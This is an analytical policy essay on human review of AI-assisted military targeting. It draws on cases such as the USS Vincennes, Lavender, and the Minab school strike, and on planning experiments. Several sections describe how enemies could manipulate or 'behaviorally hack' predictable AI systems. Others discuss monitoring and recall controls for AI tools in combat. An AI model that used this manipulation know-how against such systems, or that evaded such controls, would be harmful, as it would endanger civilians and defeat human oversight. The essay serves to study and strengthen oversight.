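Software that is nearly always right makes people less watchful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people followed wrong advice more often when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, so staff who have seen 200 good nominations in a row may be far less alert than the cadets were.

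Better software can still be worth having. If the brigade's error rate fell from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, and the reviewer's catch rate fell from a half to a fifth as a result, the errors getting through would fall from 5 to 0.8 per 100. But the remaining errors would be harder to find, and an enemy who learned how to cause them could exploit staff who no longer expected any.

Kahn and colleagues cite another review (Romeo and Conti, 2025), which found that the best designs make people think critically and check the output independently. Explanations can help, but those that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust. This supports linking each nomination to its sources instead of relying on the model's own explanation.

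There is less evidence about asking reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the system's advice. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, so there was no comparison group. In a 2021 civilian experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including requiring a first answer. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, which is very different from targeting. Still, a first answer is easy to require, and it gives the reviewer a position to defend when the system's advice differs.

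Time pressure is also hard to study in a survey. The cadets had only 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, but they were not under fire and had not been awake for 20 hours. Evidence about those conditions comes mainly from accidents.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack.

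Kahn and colleagues treat the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of algorithm aversion, in which a crew under extreme stress rejected a correct output in favour of their own wrong judgement. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner, which overstates how clear the output was. Aegis provided the correct altitude and transponder code, but people had to interpret them. An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had left. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a small display and work out whether it was rising.

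The Vincennes crew already had full authority, so giving them more would not have saved the airliner. Software that compared the crew's reports with the recorded altitude and warned the captain that they conflicted might have helped. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, accepted a wrong classification from the machine. An oversight scheme that guards only against trust in machines would miss errors like those of the Vincennes crew.

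### Lavender and Gospel

Critics often cite Israel's use of targeting systems in Gaza as a case where human review exists in name only. The Israeli military has acknowledged using Gospel, which recommends targets such as buildings, and describes it as an aid to human analysts. Much less is certain about Lavender, which reportedly identifies people as suspected militants.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. They also said that an internal check had found the system wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

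The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, also think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. *Black Box Warfare*, however, repeats the reports of 20-second approvals, although personnel in its own experiments were reluctant to follow the software.

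The experiments do not disprove the reports, because participants assessing a few strikes in a study have no queue of targets and no superior waiting for a result. If the officers' account is accurate, they may also have been following a procedure that called for very little checking. Kahn and colleagues point out that this would be an organisational failure, not automation bias. In that case, retraining the officers would achieve little unless their commanders also changed the procedure.

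Checking that a target is male catches only the error of marking a woman. It would miss a man whom the system had marked by mistake because he shared a militant's name or had bought his old phone. If the figures of 37,000 people listed and a 10 per cent error rate are both right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list.

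Human reviewers could catch every error and still not address Shereshevsky's larger worry, which is how many lawful targets an AI system can find. In his illustration, a human process finds 100 targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Armies have often attacked less than the law allows because they could not find more to attack. He and Yuval Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that use such systems, such as presuming a strike unlawful if civilian harm exceeds a fixed level. Shereshevsky acknowledges that an enemy could exploit such a threshold by placing more forces among civilians.

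### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers had phoned parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Some families were still on their way when the school was hit. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

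The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, and President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible. The table separates well-established facts from claims based on unnamed sources.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Was the building a school? | Yes, and it had been separate from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base for about ten years | Satellite images |
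| Did the United States hit it? | Almost certainly, though the government has not formally accepted blame | Press reconstruction; early military assessments described by unnamed sources |
| Was the intelligence out of date? | Yes, by years, but its exact date is not public | Satellite images; unnamed officials |
| Did the database warn commanders? | Reportedly, and they went ahead | Three unnamed sources |
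| Did AI select the school? | Unresolved | Conflicting press reports |

The school had once been part of the base. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied.

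The US military seems to have had the correct information. An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets did not know. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, said staff cuts had stopped his office's work on updating the no-strike lists, which colleagues already knew were out of date.

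The final human checks probably relied on the same outdated picture. Former military officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An internet search might have been enough to reveal the error, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

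The most damaging allegation is that senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is right, the software's alerts were correct and commanders chose not to recheck the data. Minab would then resemble the Vincennes more than the usual case of people trusting a machine too much.

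Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people, because human analysts had compiled the lists of fixed sites over many years. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models were at fault, and that Claude, the language model used with Maven, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

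These accounts may be compatible. Analysts could have put the base on a list years ago, and Maven could then have recommended it from that list. In that case, the software repeated a human error and ranked the base high in the queue, and the people approving the strike did not correct the error. The investigation may show whether this happened, but according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026), advisers to the secretary planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

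Reviewers learn from errors only if somebody tells them what went wrong. Cohen's sources said in July that Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved, and that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. Either way, other staff still choosing targets in Iran could not use the findings.

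Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This use of AI is promising because software can compare new photographs with old ones across thousands of sites, which a tired reviewer cannot do, and because the new photographs add evidence missing from the original target file. But the change would not have helped at Minab if commanders had also ignored the software's warnings.

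### When staff lose the skill to check

A reviewer needs to know what a correct answer looks like, and people usually learn that by doing the work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that AI will take over technical detail so that people can spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. If AI does take over that detail, an officer who has never had to find a launcher in raw drone footage may not notice when the software mistakes a tractor for a launcher.

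Direct evidence from military headquarters is scarce, but medicine provides some. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced specialists at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent within months afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not run a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

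The brigade could guard against this by having its analysts review some footage each week without the software and recording their scores. If the scores fell, the commander would know that the human check had weakened, even though the same number of people were still signing approvals.

### Which forms of review can catch errors

Rosa Villar, a researcher in international law, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that approving a machine-made target profile adds very little judgement. She accepts that people can judge well when software only presents information and leaves them to decide what is a target. Her argument, like the Responsible Statecraft claim that an approving officer verifies nothing, is convincing when the officer sees only a name and a score, but too strong when the officer can examine the sources and has time to make a phone call.

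The forms of review that people have proposed or used differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

| What the reviewer does | Evidence that it catches errors |
|---|---|
| Checks the target against a separate and recent source | Strong in principle, and Minab shows the cost of leaving it out; no published military trial measures the benefit |
| Gives an answer first, with a reference guide and training | Cadets rarely followed wrong advice in a simple task, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one of these |
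| Sees how well the system performed in tests | Changes how far trained people trust it; helps only if the results are accurate and current |
| Reads an explanation from the system | Made Israeli personnel as willing to approve its strikes as a human officer's; no evidence yet that they caught more errors |
| Approves a finished profile from the system's own data | None for errors in the data; it mainly ensures that a human was present |

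An analyst's separate check of an image may be less useful now than it once was. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. An analyst who disagreed with the system then was usually right. AI has improved greatly since, and once a system reads images better than the analyst, the analyst contributes mainly information that isn't in the image, such as a report that a clinic has moved into a building.

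Few results from real operations are available to show whether any of this reduces harm. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased during early American use of Maven in Somalia, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so AI may not have caused the increase. Still, having people in the process was not enough to bring harm down. Witnesses also warned Congress in September that human approval might not ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

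A force could test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security services already do this with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. In an exercise, testers could mix 100 wrong target nominations with several thousand sound ones, then count both the errors caught and the sound nominations rejected. Half of the planted errors might be visible on the screen, such as a tractor labelled as a launcher, while the other half might come from old maps or decoys.

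Suppose the reviewers caught 40 of the 50 visible errors but only 5 of the 50 that came from bad data. Their overall catch rate would be 45 per cent, close to that of the careful reviewer in the first example. To improve it much, they would need newer photographs, access to people with local knowledge, and permission to delay a strike while they asked, because looking harder at the screen would do little.

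## What does oversight cost in combat?

Delay is the most obvious drawback of oversight. A reviewer who phones the liaison officer about the farm may learn that a clinic has moved in, but the rocket launcher may fire and leave before the call ends. A force may also lose contact with the people who oversee it, hold back when it should act, reveal its rules to the enemy, or fight under outdated rules. No published trial appears to have measured these drawbacks for the complete four-part design. The evidence comes mostly from planning experiments, wargames and the rules for autonomous weapons.

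### Reviewing 600 recommendations a day

If the brigade's software makes 600 recommendations a day, reviewing them takes 50 staff hours at five minutes each but 3.3 hours at 20 seconds each. An officer can perhaps review carefully for ten hours a day, so the slower method needs five officers and the faster one a third of one officer's day. A small headquarters that moves every night will be tempted by the faster method, even though nobody can check a second source in 20 seconds.

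Reviews can be delayed even when there are enough officers for a typical hour. The software makes 25 recommendations in a typical hour, and three officers on duty could review 36. But if an enemy attack produces 60 in one hour, 24 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last to arrive waits 40 minutes. If that one concerns a launcher that stays in place for 10 minutes, the launcher will be gone before an officer reviews it. The brigade could sort the queue by deadline instead of order of arrival, so that an officer reviews the launcher before a fuel depot.

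It could also match the length of each review to the harm a mistake could do. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Recommendation | Number a day | Review | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a drone or other sensor | 480 | Check 24 of them afterwards, 5 minutes each | 2 |
| Nominate a target | 90 | Check each one, 5 minutes | 7.5 |
| Draft a strike | 30 | Check each one, 20 minutes | 10 |
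| Total | 600 | | 19.5 |

This schedule takes less than half as long as giving everything five minutes, and each strike draft gets four times as much attention. The time saved comes from the drone moves, so software would still have to check for harm that several permitted moves can cause together.

### What the timed trials found

The most useful published timings come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of planning experiments. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems from a simulated war, such as finding routes for a bomber and planning its refuelling and other support. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable.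 The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable.

If software produces a plan in one minute and a person reviews it for five, planning takes six minutes, less than a third of the time people take without the software. On these figures, a force could review plans seriously and still plan much faster.

The comparison favours the software, however, because it sets the best machine result against typical human performance. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. A viable plan may also be unlawful. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a good start. If the staff needed ten minutes to finish such a plan, they would lose more than half of the time saved.

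The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) during the experiment. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Such errors take the most review time because the plan looks sound at first.

Software can produce more solutions than people have time to review. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in an earlier DASH experiment, two suppliers' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reviewing 6,000 solutions would take 500 hours at five minutes each, or 33 hours at 20 seconds each. In practice the software would have to choose a few to show the commander, so somebody would need to audit how it chose them.

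In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 1,800 of 6,000 recommendations would be invalid, and the change would remove more than 1,200 of them. Finding such a fault before deployment saves far more time than rejecting the invalid recommendations one at a time, so even people whose main concern is speed have good reason to support specialist audits.

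Skipping a review can also waste time. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Donovan's plan looked valid but didn't account for limits on resources. The players realised this 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game.

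A five-minute check of the plan against the available resources might have saved most of that half hour. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models may well avoid this particular mistake. Still, a headquarters that measured only the time to produce a plan would have recorded Donovan as a success.

### Planned strikes and incoming missiles

A five-minute delay matters little when a force plans to attack a fixed site. Even an extra hour to compare photographs would rarely change the military result, and at Minab it might have revealed the school.

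Missile defence leaves far less time. A missile that flies at 800 metres a second and appears on radar 24 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. A five-minute review is impossible, and even a short conversation with a lawyer would use up the time needed to shoot the missile down.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any lethal engagement by a weapon that attacks autonomously. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and systems for time-critical defence would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars, who know what a road normally looks like, while operators in combat may have no such familiar baseline.

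ARI also says that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide, whereas the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. The difference matters when setting a minimum, because ten seconds is barely enough to read a screen, but in a minute a crew might ask another unit whether it can see a friendly aircraft. Whichever figure is right, a five-second minimum gives an operator only a chance to stop an obvious mistake. It would be far too short for headquarters software that nominates buildings as targets.

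### When the headquarters loses contact

A brigade that cannot reach the central body still has its commander, and it keeps its approved patterns and authorization check if they run on its own equipment. That leaves it better off than an armed drone that has lost its operator. ARI calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomous weapons, because a drone that has to wait for orders may become useless. It also calls this case very dangerous, because nobody can recall the drone if it makes a mistake. Headquarters software mostly avoids this dilemma because the people who command it are usually nearby.

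The brigade could keep using each active pattern until it expired, but nobody could widen one or install a new model. Riskier patterns should expire sooner, as the brigade's strike pattern already does. A much shorter limit, such as the 24 minutes that Sahoo's formulas can produce, would disable the software during the kind of jamming any serious enemy would attempt.

Continuing offline is also risky because a recall order may not arrive. If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 nominations and the brigade receives 90 a day, it has about a 24 per cent chance of encountering the fault at least once in three days. The central body could reduce this risk by broadcasting signed recall orders that a headquarters can receive without replying, as navies do with messages to submarines.

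Replying can be dangerous because an enemy could target a commander whose AI tool depends on a transmitting data link, according to an essay in The Cove on battlegroups (forces of about 600 to 1,200 troops). Vehicles also have little spare power or room for servers. A commander might stay at headquarters to be near the software instead of going forward with the troops, which would be a real disadvantage even if every recommendation were right.

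The hourly hashes that protect the log from tampering would need the same kind of link. A hash is often only 32 bytes, so the brigade could add it to a message it was already sending or send it on a memory card with a supply convoy. If a day's full records consisted of 30 megabytes of text and 6 gigabytes of video, a link carrying one megabit a second would take 4 minutes to send the text and more than 13 hours to send the video. When contact returned, the brigade should send the hashes first, then the text, and then only the video that specialists requested.

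Until then, the records sit in a place the enemy may overrun. The brigade could encrypt each finished entry so that only the central body can decrypt it. The brigade's server could then add to the log but not read the older entries. Staff would keep a readable copy of the last day or so for their work. If the enemy captured the server, the central body would cancel the server's access keys and assume the enemy had also read the patterns, which could be more useful to them than the log.

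If a log is destroyed, a hash held elsewhere can show that it existed, but nobody can rebuild the log from the hash. A second encrypted copy in another vehicle would help, and the drone unit and the artillery would still have their own records. Investigators should not treat a log lost to shellfire as proof of misconduct, but if one unit repeatedly lost only the logs of its worst nights, they should find out why.

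A headquarters may also lose the software itself. According to The Cove's essay, commanders who have relied on AI could become less able to cope without it and might even panic. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential fighting skills and would require fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. Manual control helps only if staff can still do the work by hand, which is another reason for them to practise with the server switched off.

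### When holding back is more dangerous than acting

In the brigade, an unanswered strike draft lapses, consistent with the rule Oktenli proposed in his Modern War Institute essay. This is clearly safer for most strikes, because the brigade can still attack a fuel depot the next day but cannot undo an attack on a clinic.

Inaction can also kill. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The crew never fired at the missiles, and the ship's automatic close-defence gun was on standby. The following year, in the same waters, the crew of USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake and shot down an airliner. Both crews had only minutes to decide, and a single default for all ships, to fire or to hold fire, would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

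A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *H* the harm that acting prevents if it is hostile, and *W* the harm that acting causes if it is not. Acting does less expected harm than holding when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *H*). The table applies this rule to three invented cases, with harm measured roughly in lives.

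| Case | Harm prevented (*H*) | Harm if wrong (*W*) | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike a depot now rather than tomorrow | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Fire at a possible missile that may be a friendly jet | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Fire at a possible missile that may be an airliner | 200 | 290 | 59% |

This formula is useful for choosing a default in advance. Under the formula, the default for missile defence depends on whether airliners use the area, so the same ship may need different settings in different seas. But nobody should use it to decide whether to fire. Dorsey's warning about treating proportionality as arithmetic applies here too, and no lawful rule would let a crew shoot at anything with a 1 per cent chance of being a missile.

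US policy already treats these situations differently. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts some operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers only "materiel targets", such as missiles, not people. The directive also states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

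Action patterns could make the same distinction if each one stated what happens when nobody answers.

| Action | If nobody answers in time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a strike on a depot | The draft lapses | The depot will still be there tomorrow |
| Draft a strike on a launcher | The system alerts a second officer, keeps a sensor on the launcher and then lets the draft lapse | Waiting is costly, but a wrong strike is irreversible |
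| Move a drone that is protecting troops | The drone stays | The troops depend on it |
| Warn units of an incoming missile | The warning goes out at once | A false alarm usually costs a few minutes in a shelter |
| Intercept a missile | An air-defence weapon follows the mode its commander has set | Nobody may have time to approve each shot |

The last action belongs to a separate weapon system with its own review. The warning needs a limit on how often it sounds, because troops who have taken shelter for ten false alarms in one night may ignore the next one.

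### When the enemy learns the rules

The brigade's staff can learn from written patterns what the software will do, but so could an enemy who obtained them. An enemy who knew what made the system act could try to avoid those conditions, or to create them on purpose and draw the brigade's sensors and staff towards something unimportant. They could also try to cause a pause at a bad moment if they knew what made the system stop. ARI, drawing on Paul Scharre's work, describes a system whose behaviour an enemy can predict as "susceptible to behavioral hacking".

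Such an attack could have a diplomatic purpose as well as a military one. Senator Gallego warned in June that an accident involving an American system could cost the United States its access to a base or another country's airspace. A hostile state might therefore manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an accident. Untested weaknesses make a system easier to manipulate, so this risk is an argument against rushing as well as against predictability.

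Leaving the rules unwritten would not remove the problem. Every headquarters that runs the same model shares its weaknesses, and an enemy can discover some of them by watching how it reacts. ARI cites experiments in which pieces of tape on a stop sign caused an image-recognition system to read it as a speed limit, although there was no written rule for an attacker to steal. Armies have always studied their opponents' habits too, but a brigade commander who notices a trick can change behaviour the same night, while a pattern may stay the same until the specialists revise it.

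Secrecy alone is weak protection because a library in use at 50 headquarters will probably leak. The specialists should test each pattern on the assumption that the enemy has read it. They could also keep some patterns unused until a war. Armed forces already do this with certain radar and radio settings, called wartime reserve modes, which would lose much of their value if an enemy had studied them beforehand. However, staff would get little practice with the reserved patterns.

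Random variation can help if the force chooses carefully what to vary. If the drone flies towards every unexplained radio signal, the enemy can always move it with one fake transmitter. If it responds to half of them at random, the enemy cannot rely on moving it at a chosen moment. The brigade would sometimes miss a real signal, and the specialists would have to decide whether the unpredictability was worth that. They should not vary who must approve a strike or when the system will ask for help. Sahoo's randomised thresholds come close to varying these.

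Some limits should stay predictable. An enemy who knows that the brigade will not attack a working hospital may hide equipment nearby, but the law already accepts that risk to protect patients. Publishing such limits may also help civilians decide where to shelter.

### When the patterns are out of date

Project Maven shows how an enemy or a new theatre can make unchanged software obsolete. According to ARI, its image recognition was first trained on data from American operations in the Middle East, particularly Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to monitor refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it did not work well enough to be useful. The developers needed satellite images of Ukraine to retrain it. An approval based on Afghan footage would still have looked valid, because the software was the same.

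How much this matters depends on how fast the enemy changes and the specialists respond. If the enemy adopts a new method every 30 days and the force takes 20 days to notice it and approve a revised pattern, the pattern is current for only 10 of every 30 days, or 33 per cent of the time. Cutting the response to 5 days raises that to 25 days, or 83 per cent. A force that takes more than 30 days never has a current pattern.

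Directive 3000.09 addresses half of this problem. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data, and the force must show, before fielding the weapon, that it can correct unintended behaviour in time. But the directive sets no deadline for officials to approve the changed weapon, so they may take two months to approve code that took two days to write.

The rules can also lag. The directive went ten years between editions, and CSIS points out that the White House memorandum of June 2026 put it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, three months after the deadline. The House Armed Services Committee's draft bill would require rules for the "rapid revalidation" of AI that influences the use of force. This would address the delay more directly than an annual policy review.

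Hegseth has already pushed for faster approvals against drones, a threat that changes quickly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued the directive in October 2026, and that a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy". He then issued guidance on the lengthy process of approving counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Speed makes good sense here because these weapons mainly shoot at uncrewed machines, but it is a weaker precedent for software that decides which buildings to nominate as targets.

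The specialists could respond faster if they approved ranges instead of single values. They might test the brigade's software at every confidence threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, and a commander could then change the threshold within that range the same night. A small on-call team could handle modest changes, such as a new type of camouflage net, within a day or two by repeating only the affected tests. New kinds of target or a new model would still need the full audit.

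### Emergency exceptions

Even a fast process will sometimes be too slow. If the enemy's launchers begin to leave within 8 minutes, and the brigade rarely gets a second source in that time, the strike pattern, which requires two sources, would block nearly every useful draft. The commander could still order a strike without the software, but would lose its help when time was shortest. An emergency exception might let the system draft strikes from one source for a night, with a warning on the screen and the usual legal advice and approval.

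The closest American precedent is the waiver in Directive 3000.09. In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement still apply. An exception for headquarters software could likewise suspend one precondition and leave the rest in force.

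The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of a waiver, which adds some scrutiny. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The law also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon could not avoid the requirement by issuing a new edition.

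But neither the directive nor this law sets a maximum duration for waivers. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon does not have to tell Congress if it extends a waiver beyond the expected period. They recommend an update whenever that happens and regular reports on open-ended waivers. The Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law, but Basumallik and colleagues find that it does not directly address waivers.

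The White House's June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policy. Agencies can waive this rule for no more than a year, and they must report waivers to two of the president's advisers (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Waivers that allow the use of unreviewed weapons have no such time limit.

For a headquarters, even the 30-day notice would be slow. At 30 strike drafts a day, the brigade could produce 900 before anyone outside the Pentagon heard of the exception. And a deputy secretary in Washington is too remote to decide what a brigade needs tonight. A workable exception would need tighter limits and a closer authority, perhaps along these lines:

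- **Authority:** The division commander, one level above the brigade, grants the exception after taking legal advice. If the brigade cannot reach the division, its own commander may grant one for 6 hours.
- **Scope:** It suspends one precondition of one pattern. It cannot suspend the no-strike list, legal advice or the commander's approval.
- **Duration:** It ends after 24 hours. A more senior commander may renew it once, and after that the specialists have to approve a new pattern.
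- **Logging:** The system marks every action that depends on the exception, and the commander records the reason in his or her own words.
- **Later review:** Specialists examine all of those actions within 7 days and decide whether to change the pattern.

The limits on renewal matter most. Without them, a tired staff could renew the exception every morning until it became the normal rule, without anyone auditing it. The central body can also learn from frequent exceptions. If 20 headquarters ask to suspend the same precondition in a week, the pattern is probably out of date, and the specialists should change it before the next request.

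### The four views and the five costs

Each view limits some of these drawbacks by accepting others. The ratings in the table are judgements, not measurements, and apply to a force that follows one view without borrowing from the rest.

| Cost | Approve actions in advance | Rely on the commander | Monitor centrally | Keep oversight light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Low in battle, high beforehand | High; up to 50 staff hours a day for 600 recommendations | Low, except during a recall | Lowest at first, but a bad plan can waste time later |
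| Lost communications | Low until the patterns expire | Low if the commander is with the software | High; recalls and records may not get through | Low for approvals, but fixes may not arrive |
| Inaction by default | High if every pattern holds; moderate if defaults differ | High when the commander is busy or out of reach | Moderate; a recall removes a tool the staff may need | Low, with a greater risk of wrongful action |
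| Predictability | High if the library leaks | Lower, because commanders differ | Moderate; the central records are a valuable target | Moderate; an enemy can still study a shared model |
| Outdated patterns | High unless specialists revise them quickly | Low for the commander's own decisions, though the model may be outdated | Moderate; it can spot a change early but still needs an audit | Low delay, but a high risk from untested changes |
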